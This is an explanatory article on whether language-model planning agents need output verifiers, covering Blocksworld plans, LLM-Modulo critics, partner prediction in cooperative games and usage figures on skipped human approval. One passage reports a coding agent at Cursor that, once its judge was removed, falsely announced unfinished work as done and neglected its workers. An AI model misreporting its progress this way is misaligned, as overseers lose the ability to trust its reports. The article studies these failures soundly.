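# Whether Language-Model Planning Agents Can Skip Output Verification, and What Uncaught Errors Do to Coordination

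## Planning agents, verifiers and predictions of a partner

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a course of action that leads from the present situation to a goal. Specialised search programs have done this for decades, and more recently developers have also used large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. In a planning agent, a language model chooses a sequence of actions, or just the next one, towards a goal. The actions may move a robot, change a file of code or cook soup in a video game. Because language models make mistakes, many builders add a verifier, a component that checks the model's output and can reject it before the system acts on it. Others leave the verifier out to save time and keep the system simple. Much of the disagreement between these builders concerns ordinary planning errors. A partner adds a further difficulty, because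 the agent's choice of action then depends on a guess about what the partner will do.

### The agent loop

A language model has no direct access to a kitchen or a computer screen, so software has to turn the situation into text and the model's answer into action. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a typical arrangement in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. A state encoding module writes out where things are and what each player holds. The model receives this description and a list of currently available actions, and answers with an action in ordinary language. An action controller translates the answer into a command, the environment executes it, and the encoding module describes the new state for the next round.

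Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, call the translation step "grounding". In their cooking game, it breaks a choice such as fetching an onion from a dispenser into single moves. It also filters out actions that are infeasible in the current game state, so even this fairly plain agent contains a small verifier. A memory supplies the model with the rules, the current observation and its earlier actions.

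*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes the same loop mathematically. At each step t, the agent observes a state s<sub>t</sub> and selects an action a<sub>t</sub>, and the environment moves to a new state s<sub>t+1</sub> with a probability that depends on both. For a language-model agent, the state is the history of the interaction so far, and the action is text, such as a reply, a code edit or a call to an outside tool.

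*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) separates an offline regime, in which the model returns a complete plan, from an online one, in which it acts step by step. Within the online regime, it also distinguishes calls that only inspect the state from calls that change it. A verifier can check a complete plan before the agent takes its first action. When the agent acts step by step, the verifier can check only one action at a time, and an action can be legal without the agent making progress toward its goal.

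### Valid and invalid plans

Blocksworld is the standard small example. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and a hand can move one block at a time using four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, and unstack it from another block. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives each action preconditions, which must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is "clear", with nothing on top of it. It can stack a block only if it is holding that block and the block underneath is clear.

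In a three-block example, C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

| Plan | Actions in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | unstack C from A; put down C; pick up B; stack B on C; pick up A; stack A on B | The tower stands |
| Breaks a precondition | unstack C from A; put down C; pick up A; stack A on B; pick up B; stack B on C | Step 5 fails, because A is on top of B |
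| Legal but misses the goal | unstack C from A; put down C; pick up A; stack A on B | Every step works, but B is on the table instead of on C |

Both faulty plans come from the same plausible idea of putting A on B first because the goal mentions it. The hand can legally do that, but it then has to undo the work before it can put B on C.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues state the definition formally. A planning task has an initial state s<sub>0</sub>, a set of goal states G and a transition function γ. If an action is applicable in a state, γ gives the next state; otherwise, γ is undefined. A plan a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>T</sub> is executable if each action a<sub>t</sub> is applicable in state s<sub>t−1</sub>, where s<sub>t</sub> = γ(s<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). It is valid if it is executable and s<sub>T</sub> is in G. The third plan in the table is therefore executable but invalid.

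A model can also fail by producing malformed output, for instance by naming a block that does not exist. An agent acting step by step may use up its budget of calls before it finishes. A model may also declare a solvable task impossible, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues count as false abstention.

### What a verifier can check

Four properties of an agent's output need separating, because different means settle them and the answers arrive at different times.

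| Property | Example of a failure | What can settle it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The reply names an unknown block | A parser | Before the action |
| Legality | The hand reaches for a covered block | A sound validator, or a refusal by the environment | Before the action, or during it |
| Reaching the goal | The tower lacks its lowest block | A sound validator, a model judge, or inspection of the final state | Before the action if the verifier has the whole plan, otherwise at the end |
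| Truth of a prediction | The partner waits instead of moving | Observation of what the partner does | After the partner acts |

A sound validator applies the formal rules of the task and never accepts a plan that breaks them. The validator for Blocksworld is a program named VAL, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes as simulating the candidate plan symbolically and checking each action's preconditions, then the final goal. A validator can also explain why it rejected a plan. The feedback messages in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) give the model the number of the failing step and the unmet precondition; for the second plan above, that would be step 5 and the requirement that B be clear. Validators need the task's rules written in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language).

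Where nobody has written the rules down, builders often use a model judge, a verifier that is itself a language model. It can make a false acceptance by passing a wrong output, or a false rejection by refusing a right one. Soundness rules out only false acceptances, so a program that refused every plan would be sound but useless. An exact simulator such as VAL rules out both errors, provided the written rules match the world. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) calls the model judge a "stochastic estimator" and warns against treating it as an oracle. It recommends establishing in advance, by execution, which criteria a verifier can check.

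A planner can also judge its own output. In the card game Hanabi, Agashe and colleagues prompt the model a second time to confirm that its chosen move is appropriate and will not cause a fatal error. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, separates the planner from the judge. Its gates are deterministic structural checks, and a judge is a model call used for one question that gates cannot settle. The judge has authority because a controller enforces its verdict, and the design makes no assumption about the model's reliability.

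Researchers do not agree on what "verifier" means. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues write that model judges "are not verifiers". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term more broadly. Its verification techniques include language models acting as critics or judges, model checking (testing a formal model of the plan against stated properties), static analysis of a workflow before it runs, and theorem proving. It treats enforcement, such as a monitor that blocks an unsafe action while the agent is running, as separate from verification. The broader usage makes it easier to compare systems that use model judges with designs such as LLM-Modulo, which rely on sound external verifiers for correctness.

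The environment can also act as a check by refusing impossible actions. How well this works depends on what happens after a refusal. In the online tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a badly formed call only returns an error, but an inapplicable action ends the episode. They chose this stricter rule for inapplicable actions because, in a deployed system, such an action could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

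### Adding a partner

Two games recur in research on agents that work together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies that if both cooks try to enter the same square at once, neither moves.

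Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The team builds five stacks, one per colour, each from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token on a hint about the colour or rank of a teammate's cards. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

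In either game, the best action depends on what the other player is about to do. A partner prediction is an agent's explicit guess at that next action, which it uses to choose its own. The underlying ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, is to predict people's actions by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, stress that people apply it recursively, to what others believe about their own beliefs. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives the example of David, who may think that there is a newspaper on the table (order 0), that Jessica knows it is there (order 1), or that Jack believes Jessica knows (order 2).

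Mu and colleagues turn these orders into rules for choosing an action. Let Q(s, b, a) be the reward the pair can expect from state s if the partner does b and the agent does a.

- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and picks the action that looks best in the current state.
- An order-1 agent assumes an order-0 partner. It works out what such a partner would do, calls that b, and picks the a that maximises Q(s, b, a).
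- An order-2 agent assumes an order-1 partner, works out b on that assumption, and maximises the same quantity.

Suppose two cooks, each with an onion, stand one step from the only free square in front of the pot. An order-0 cook steps forward. An order-1 cook expects its partner to step forward, so it waits. An order-2 cook expects its partner to wait, so it steps forward. An order-1 cook works well with an order-0 cook, but two order-1 cooks both wait because each expects the other to move. A higher order therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction, since a cook of any order relies on an assumption about its partner that may be wrong.

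The definition allows orders higher than 2. *Game Theory of Mind* points out that inferring the aims of a player who is inferring yours leads to an infinite regress, so any working model has to stop at some finite order. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, partly because studies suggest that people seldom go further.

Whether a prediction holds also depends on where the partner came from. In self-play, an agent works with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. In cross-play, it meets an agent built independently. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time.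 An agent trained separately cannot tell which one they settled on. If two agents that have not trained together each pick at random among the nine, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would do far better to choose the tenth lever and score 0.9. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the same problem in driving, where each training run settles at random on swerving left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet.

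Researchers measure the effect as a gap between two averages. The self-play score is the expected reward of a pair that trained together. For the cross-play score, researchers take two such pairs, swap their second players, and average the results of the two new pairs. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026), the usual test of "independently built" agents trains one implementation several times from different random starting points, though ideally separate parties would each write their own. Agashe and colleagues use the terms more loosely for language-model agents, which may need no training for the game. In their usage, self-play means playing with partners of the same type, and cross-play means playing with partners the agent has not met.

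Many language-model agents choose their actions in two stages. The model first predicts the partner's behaviour. The system then adds that prediction to the description of the state, and the model uses both to choose its own action. Mu and colleagues build their fixed-order agents this way, as well as an adaptive agent that estimates the partner's order from earlier moves. Because the prediction is a separate piece of text, it can be right or wrong independently of the action that follows.

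### Legal actions that rest on false predictions

A legality check on an agent's own action uses only the current state and that action. Neither includes the partner's next move, so the check cannot establish whether the agent predicted that move correctly.

In an Overcooked example from Carroll and colleagues, a human player stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the AI agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. In this layout, the best plan is for the human to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human seems about to fetch a dish. An agent that expects optimal play predicts that the human will turn back for the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. The rules allow every step of that walk, so a validator would pass them all, but the two players would still fail to coordinate.

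A more elaborate validator could test both players' moves together and catch conflicts such as two cooks heading for the same square. But when the agent has to choose its move, the validator can only test it against the partner's predicted move. If the prediction is wrong, the result applies to a situation that will not occur.

The difference between a legal move and a sensible one is even clearer in Hanabi. The rules let a player play a card they know nothing about, at the risk of losing one of the team's three lives. Hints often convey more than their literal content. A player may point out a teammate's red card, expecting the teammate to infer that it is safe to play because there would otherwise be little reason to mention it. The rules determine whether the hint is allowed, but not whether the teammate will draw that inference.

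*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early two-stage agent that plays Overcooked, uses separate mechanisms to check its own plans and its predictions about its teammate. Its "Verificator" tests whether the agent's intended skill is possible in the current state. If it isn't, the Verificator looks for the precondition that fails and has the model plan again. "Belief Correction" compares the teammate's predicted intention with what the teammate then did, and either replaces the prediction in memory or marks it as wrong. Because this comparison happens after the teammate acts, it can improve later predictions but can't prevent the action that the agent based on the false one.

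## The case for acting on unverified output

The clearest published statement of this view is in a paper by Mu and colleagues on agents that play Overcooked and other coordination games. They add no component to verify output because they say state-of-the-art language models already offer "sufficiently reliable output quality for most planning tasks". They note that this also lets the agent respond faster and keeps the system simpler. The claim is a one-sentence aside in a paper about theory-of-mind orders, and they give no measurements to support it. Elsewhere, they cite earlier agents for robot control, industrial automation and open-world games as evidence that language models "can make reliable decisions".

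### The agent behind the claim

At every step, Mu and colleagues' agent runs four modules in sequence: state encoding, theory of mind, decision and action control. The theory-of-mind module, which predicts the partner's next action, takes most of the computation. An order-2 agent predicts its partner by running a simulated order-1 agent, which in turn runs a simulated order-0 agent. If each of these three agents makes one call to the language model, a move takes three calls. The adaptive agent simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2, which takes one, two and three calls, and then makes its own decision, for a total of seven calls unless it reuses some of the answers. A model judge that inspected every answer would double the number of calls, so Mu and colleagues had good reason to want to avoid one. Without a judge, nothing checks the intermediate answers before the decision module uses them.

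In the main experiments, every agent ran on LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that Meta released in December 2024. Mu and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, to 0.1, so the model nearly always gave its likeliest answer. They ran each pairing of agents 30 times on each task:

- In a repeated matrix game, two agents choose A or B at the same moment for 15 rounds. Each earns 5 points whenever the choices differ and nothing when they match.
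- In two grid games, each agent has to reach its own goal within 30 steps without colliding with the other or swapping places with it.
- In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, the agents have 100 steps to cook and deliver onion soup.

### Why a builder might leave the verifier out

Mu and colleagues give their reasons briefly, but a builder could defend the same choice at more length, starting with how fast models improve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an engineer's account of building whole applications with three agents: a planner that wrote the specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and reported bugs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator graded each stage of the work and caught meaningful faults throughout. With its successor, Opus 4.6, the generator could often handle alone what had previously needed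 checking, and on those tasks the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead". The engineer concludes that every component around a model rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

The same engineer kept the evaluator for work at the edge of the model's ability, where it still helped. These are one person's judgements from reviewing a series of builds, without error counts. They support leaving out a verifier when a task is well within what the model does reliably. A builder has to establish what that range is for each model and each kind of task.

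Giving the model a closed list of actions at every step, as Mu and colleagues do, makes its job easier. A model that writes a complete Blocksworld plan has to work out where every block will be after each move, and one mistake can make a later step illegal. If software computes the legal moves in the current state and lists them, any answer on the list is legal. The model can still choose a legal move that doesn't help or give an answer that isn't on the list, though the controller can catch the second error by comparing text.

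Choosing afresh at each step limits the damage from a wrong move. Suppose a task takes 50 correct actions and the model chooses wrongly 2% of the time, with each error independent of the others. If it writes the whole plan in advance, the chance that all 50 actions are right is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. If it instead chooses one action at a time from an updated description of the state, and a wrong action undoes only one earlier action, it advances by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 actions per step on average. It then finishes in about 50 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 52 steps, two more than it would need without errors.

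That calculation assumes that the agent can undo its errors and that the errors are independent. The first assumption is roughly true of a cook who walks the wrong way, but not of a Hanabi player, whose team loses the game after three wrong plays. As for the second, a model at a temperature of 0.1 will probably repeat its answer when it sees the same description again, so replanning can reproduce the mistake. This happened in the matrix game of Mu and colleagues, where two order-1 agents each kept waiting for the other to switch and scored nothing in all 30 runs.

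The remaining argument is that verification takes time, and a partner keeps moving in the meantime. An agent may correctly choose to step up to the pot, spend a few seconds confirming the choice, and find the square occupied. A slightly worse action taken at once could have earned more. Agashe and colleagues considered their language-model agents too slow for real-time use in their existing form, and left an extra reasoning step out of their Overcooked agent because of its latency and cost.

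When many agents share one piece of work, insisting that every change be correct can delay all of them. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an experiment in which hundreds of agents at Cursor, an AI code editor company, wrote a web browser together. At one point the system required every commit, or saved change, to be completely correct. A single typo could then bring everything to a halt, because many agents rushed to fix the same fault and got in each other's way. Once Lin's team allowed some errors through, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, and suggests a final clean-up pass before release, which would postpone some verification rather than abandon it.

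In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) explains a similar choice at OpenAI: "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible where agents produce less work, since people could then keep up with reviewing it.

Most agents in commercial use are under less time pressure than a cook in Overcooked. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams about systems already serving users. Among the surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 teams needed real-time responses, including those building voice agents. A verifier that takes several seconds would not make most of these agents too slow.

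### What the experiments support

Mu and colleagues' experiments do not test their claim about verification. Every language-model agent in the paper runs without a verifier, so the results can't show how many errors a verifier would have caught or how much time the agents saved without one. Saving time would not have affected the scores anyway, because the games count steps rather than seconds.

The results contain some indirect evidence of reliability. When the two agents' theory-of-mind orders were compatible, the pair earned the maximum score in every run of the matrix game, which would not have been possible if the model often produced nonsense. But the matrix game offers only two choices, and Mu and colleagues suggest that the agents' decisions were further from optimal in Overcooked because it is harder and has more possible actions. That counts against extending a result from small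 games to "most planning tasks".

The model was also not state of the art. Ten of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which were the leading models at the time. A stronger model should do at least as well on the same games, which partly supports the case for skipping verification, but this support does not extend to longer or less forgiving tasks, which the paper does not cover.

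More importantly, the agent is less free of verification than the sentence suggests. The model is given a list of the actions it may take, and the controller has to match its answer to a command that the game can execute. Together, these steps do much of the format and legality checking that a verifier does in other designs. Mu and colleagues do not check whether a permitted action is sensible or whether the prediction behind it is plausible. Their experience therefore offers little guidance to a builder whose agent writes free-form commands, or whose software cannot compute which actions are available.

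The two-stage design comes from two earlier projects, both of which included a verifier. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Verificator from ProAgent, its success rate over 100 steps dropped to 20%. Agashe and colleagues tested a Hanabi agent based on GPT-4-turbo without its theory-of-mind step. When they also removed self-verification, its average score fell from 10.33 to 4.33 out of 25, and the agents lost all three lives before the end of every game. Both projects used models that are now old, so their results do not settle whether a current model needs verification.

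Agashe and colleagues added self-verification only for Hanabi, because the game leaves little room for error. In Overcooked, their agent relied on the filter that removes infeasible actions, and it still outscored specially trained agents in three of five kitchens. This difference fits the argument about replanning. An agent can do well without a separate verifier when software screens out impossible actions and a bad choice wastes only a few steps, but the same model may need one when its mistakes can't be undone.

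### How often agents run unverified

The most detailed usage figures concern human approval, which is only one form of verification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

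Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This resembles acting on the assumption that errors will be easy to correct, and it works only if the user notices the error in time to reverse it.

Later figures suggest that many users had stopped checking commands one by one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer directly. When the program asks for permission, users agree 97% of the time. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not in itself show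 carelessness, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the figure is not an error rate. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that plans are generally good enough to carry out without review.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier now blocks actions it labels irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Fewer actions may now run without any check, even though people approve fewer of them. But the classifier screens for dangerous actions, so a harmless action that is part of a bad plan can pass.

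Human involvement appears to be more common outside Claude Code. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of an outside program or service) made by customers' agents through its public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from limited context, which did not include checks that customers carry out elsewhere in their systems.

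The businesses that Pan and colleagues studied were more cautious still. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Among systems whose builders described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check outputs for correctness, 52% used model judges, and 42% used rules. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a predefined workflow. Only one let its agent explore without such constraints, in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' own professional networks, and practice may have loosened since it ended in late 2025. Its results don't suggest that companies routinely let planning agents act without any human or automated check on the result.

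Some developers have deliberately removed a reviewer. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor had dropped its "integrator", an agent that handled quality control and resolved conflicts between changes. Hundreds of worker agents had to pass their code through it, and it caused more delays than it solved. The workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Lin wrote that a judge agent still decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue.

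Lin's fuller account describes a version that also dropped the judge, to keep the system simple and because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The lead agent then began to stop at random, neglect its workers and announce that the job was finished when it wasn't. The judge's job had been to catch such false announcements. However, Lin's team had removed the separate planner in the same redesign, and Lin blames the trouble on giving one agent too many roles. The final design also has no separate judge, but the team managed without one only after reorganising the rest of the system into planners and workers.

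Lopopolo describes an OpenAI team that made human review optional for a product with roughly a million lines of code, all written by agents. The team merged about 1,500 sets of changes over five months, with few checks that could block a merge. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated that work. Agents still review their own changes and ask other agents for reviews, repeating this until all the reviewing agents approve. Custom rule checkers and structural tests enforce the architecture.

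## The cases for verifying every plan and for verifying selectively

The opposite policy is to execute a plan only after a sound validator has accepted it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a language model is a good source of ideas for plans but can't guarantee that any of them will work. In their design, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes plans and separate programs check whether they are correct.

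The title makes a strong claim about models that are now old. The design does not depend on that claim, because a sound validator blocks invalid plans whether they are common or rare, and a better model only reduces the number to block.

### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati and colleagues call their verifiers "critics". The system runs in a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
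2. A reformulator, which can be another call to a language model, translates the plan into the notation that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test correctness, such as the order of actions, their timing and the resources they use. VAL is a critic of this kind. Soft critics comment on style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it for execution.
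5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again, until the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

The criticism can be just "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested repair. People help write the rules once for each kind of task and may clarify each new problem, but they don't take part in the loop, because prompting the model repeatedly would take too much of their time, and a person who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing.

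If the hard critics are sound, the loop never outputs a plan that breaks their rules. It may still end without a plan, because finding one depends on whether the model can generate a correct candidate.

### The Blocksworld evidence

The experiments behind this design are dated, since they used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave it 100 random Blocksworld problems. Its first plan was valid for 40 of them. When VAL checked each plan and returned the errors, for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached a valid plan for 88 problems, after about four rounds on average. When a second copy of GPT-4 checked the plans instead, it reached a valid plan for only 55.

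The loops also differed in whether the system caught their failures. It detected that it had no valid plan for the 12 problems that the VAL loop did not solve. The loop with the judge ended with 45 invalid plans, and a robot connected to that loop would have tried to carry out the 38 that the judge had approved.

Detailed criticism mattered less than a correct judgment of whether the plan was valid. On 50 problems, GPT-4 produced a valid plan in 74% of cases when told only that its plan was invalid. Naming the first error raised this to 86%, and listing all the errors gave no further gain.

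The loop still needs a model that can produce plausible candidate plans. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that VAL's feedback enabled GPT-4 to solve 82% of a sample of Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, and 70% of a similar sample from a delivery task. Kambhampati and colleagues report that accuracy reached only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with disguised names for the actions and objects.

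Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues later tried the loop on four scheduling tasks, with a limit of 10 rounds (*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, 2024). GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56% to 83% at finding meeting times that suited everyone's calendar, and from 8% to 24% at planning travel itineraries with budgets and other constraints. The critics let no faulty itinerary through, but about three-quarters of the travel requests ended without an itinerary.

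### Tasks without formal rules

The main objection to LLM-Modulo is that many real tasks, such as planning a wedding or negotiating a business deal, have no formal rules like those of Blocksworld to verify a plan against. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that building a verifier can take substantial work, and that even a simulator has to be written.

They reply that language models can do much of this work. A model can draft the actions, preconditions and effects of a new task, and an expert can correct the draft once. A validator can then apply the corrected rules to every later plan. Simulators and unit tests can also serve as critics. If no critic can judge the whole plan, several can each check one part. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, in which human and automated reviewers can at best certify that they have "no objection" to a plan.

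Gundawar and colleagues tested part of this reply by asking GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for their scheduling tasks. After minor fixes, such as correcting how the code called other functions, these critics worked as well as the ones that came with the benchmarks. That is encouraging, but the existing critics also provided a standard for comparison. Without one, a builder would find it much harder to notice that a critic omits a rule. The "no objection" approach has a similar weakness, because it gives no protection against a fault that no reviewer's part covers.

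Many tasks mix conditions that code can settle with conditions that need judgement. According to *Not Self-Decidable*, a system that uses code to check a condition that needs judgement will miss violations silently, and every copy of the agent will repeat the mistake. Using a model judge where code would have sufficed only wastes a call. These errors compound when a rule has several conditions. A system that chooses the right verifier 95% of the time handles a five-condition rule correctly only 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77% of the time.

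Partial rules can still catch many errors without a formal model of what the user wants. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly refused 10% of valid ones. Its simplest tests, which check the command's syntax and whether the named program exists, caught half of all the errors without refusing any valid commands.

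The reply does not apply to partner predictions. An agent can only estimate how often these predictions are right, which is closer to verifying selectively.

### Measuring reliability role by role

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of work on robots and other autonomous systems, recommends treating language models the way engineers treat noisy sensors and faulty software. Engineers measure how often each component goes wrong and limit how far the system relies on it. Samani and Atkeson recommend measuring a language model separately for each role it plays.

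GPT-4 served as both planner and judge in the Blocksworld study. Its reliability as a planner was 0.40, the share of its first plans that were valid. The figure of 0.88 describes the whole loop, including VAL. Measuring its reliability as a judge requires two figures, one for false acceptances and one for false rejections. An agent that also predicts what its partner will do has a further role. Samani and Atkeson would class it as a "consequence modeler," a component that predicts an outcome before anyone can measure it. The share of valid plans does not measure how accurate those predictions are.

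Checking a plan before using it is one of the review's six ways to adjust reliance on a model. A system can also give the job to another component, give the model's answer less weight, ask for answers less often, drop an answer already in use, or limit the model's options. The agent built by Mu and colleagues limits the model's options by listing the available actions.

### When a check is worth its cost

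Samani and Atkeson recommend verifying when the expected cost of acting directly exceeds the expected cost of checking, including the verifier's own mistakes. Six quantities turn this into a formula:

- p is the share of plans that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong plans that the verifier catches.
- f is the share of right plans that it refuses.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong plan, beyond the cost of catching and replacing it.
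- R is the cost of a false rejection.
- c is the cost of one check.

Without a check, the expected loss per plan is pL. With a check, the builder pays c every time, still suffers the loss from wrong plans that the verifier misses, and pays for right plans that it refuses. The total is c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fR. Checking is cheaper when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to:

**p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R**

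The left side is the loss that the verifier prevents, and the right side is what it costs.

The GPT-4 judge refused 7 of the 45 invalid plans, accepted the other 38, and refused 1 of the 55 valid plans, so p = 0.45, d = 7/45 ≈ 0.16 and f = 1/55 ≈ 0.02. With these values, the rule becomes 0.07L > c + 0.01R. If replacing a wrongly refused plan costs as much as five checks, the judge is worth using when a wrong plan costs more than 15 times as much as a check.

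An exact validator such as VAL has d = 1 and f = 0. At the same error rate, the rule becomes 0.45L > c, so the validator is worth running once the loss from a wrong plan (L) is more than 2.2 times the burden of a check (c). If the model improves until only 1% of its plans are wrong, L must be more than 100 times c for the validator and about 700 times c for the judge.

These figures probably make the judge look worse than it was. They cover only the last plan for each problem, and the loop stopped as soon as the judge accepted a plan, so they omit every invalid plan it correctly rejected before the last one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a GPT-4 judge accepted 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans and refused 24 of 155 valid ones. That judge caught far more errors, but it also refused far more valid plans.

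| Verifier | Share of wrong plans (p) | Verify when L exceeds | If R = 5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact validator | 0.45 | 2.2c | 2.2c |
| GPT-4 judge, 2023 figures | 0.45 | 14c + 0.14R | 15c |
| GPT-4 judge, 2024 figures | 0.45 | 2.7c + 0.23R | 3.9c |
| Exact validator | 0.01 | 100c | 100c |
| GPT-4 judge, 2023 figures | 0.01 | 643c + 12R | 701c |
| GPT-4 judge, 2024 figures | 0.01 | 123c + 19R | 217c |

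The cost c is for one check by the verifier in that row, so a threshold of 100c may be small for a fast program and large for a slow judge. The rows with p = 0.01 assume that the judge's error rates stay the same as the planner improves. A better planner's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower d. A builder using a newer judge would need to measure that judge's error rates on the plans it will check.

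### What "reliable enough" means

Solving the rule for p shows that verification is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds (c + fR) ÷ (dL + fR), or c/L for an exact validator. Whether a model is reliable enough to skip verification therefore depends on the loss and the verifier.

Suppose a robot's planner is wrong 1% of the time and an exact check takes one second. If a wrong plan wastes 30 seconds, checking saves time on average only when the error rate is above 1/30, or 3.3%, so the builder can skip the check. If a wrong plan ruins an hour's work, the threshold falls to 1/3,600, or about 0.03%, and the same planner is far too unreliable to go unchecked. If the check takes a ten-thousandth of a second, it is worth running even when a wrong plan wastes only 30 seconds. Mu and colleagues' statement that models are sufficiently reliable for most planning tasks does not specify how long a check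 takes or how much time a wrong plan wastes.

Checks differ greatly in how long they take. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured 59 microseconds for a program that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one and 3.16 seconds for a language model acting as judge, which is more than 50,000 times as long. When a check is as fast and exact as the program, the selective rule almost always calls for verification, so it is consistent with the position of Kambhampati and colleagues wherever such a validator exists. Samani and Atkeson also recommend an independent validator or similar safeguard against errors that matter even when rare.

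A builder can instead use a validator to reduce the error rate p before deployment. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) ran a model on training problems, found the first invalid step in each plan and added the correct answer for that step to the prompt. With 60 training problems, the share of valid plans in a small grid world rose to 89%, compared with 59% for the best alternative. The agent then needed no validator while running. At an error rate of 11%, however, an exact check would still be worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong plan outweighed the effort of about nine checks.

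### Choosing what to verify

The loss L can vary from one action to the next, even when the model and its information stay the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, describe an agent that stored a delivery address 60 days ago. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

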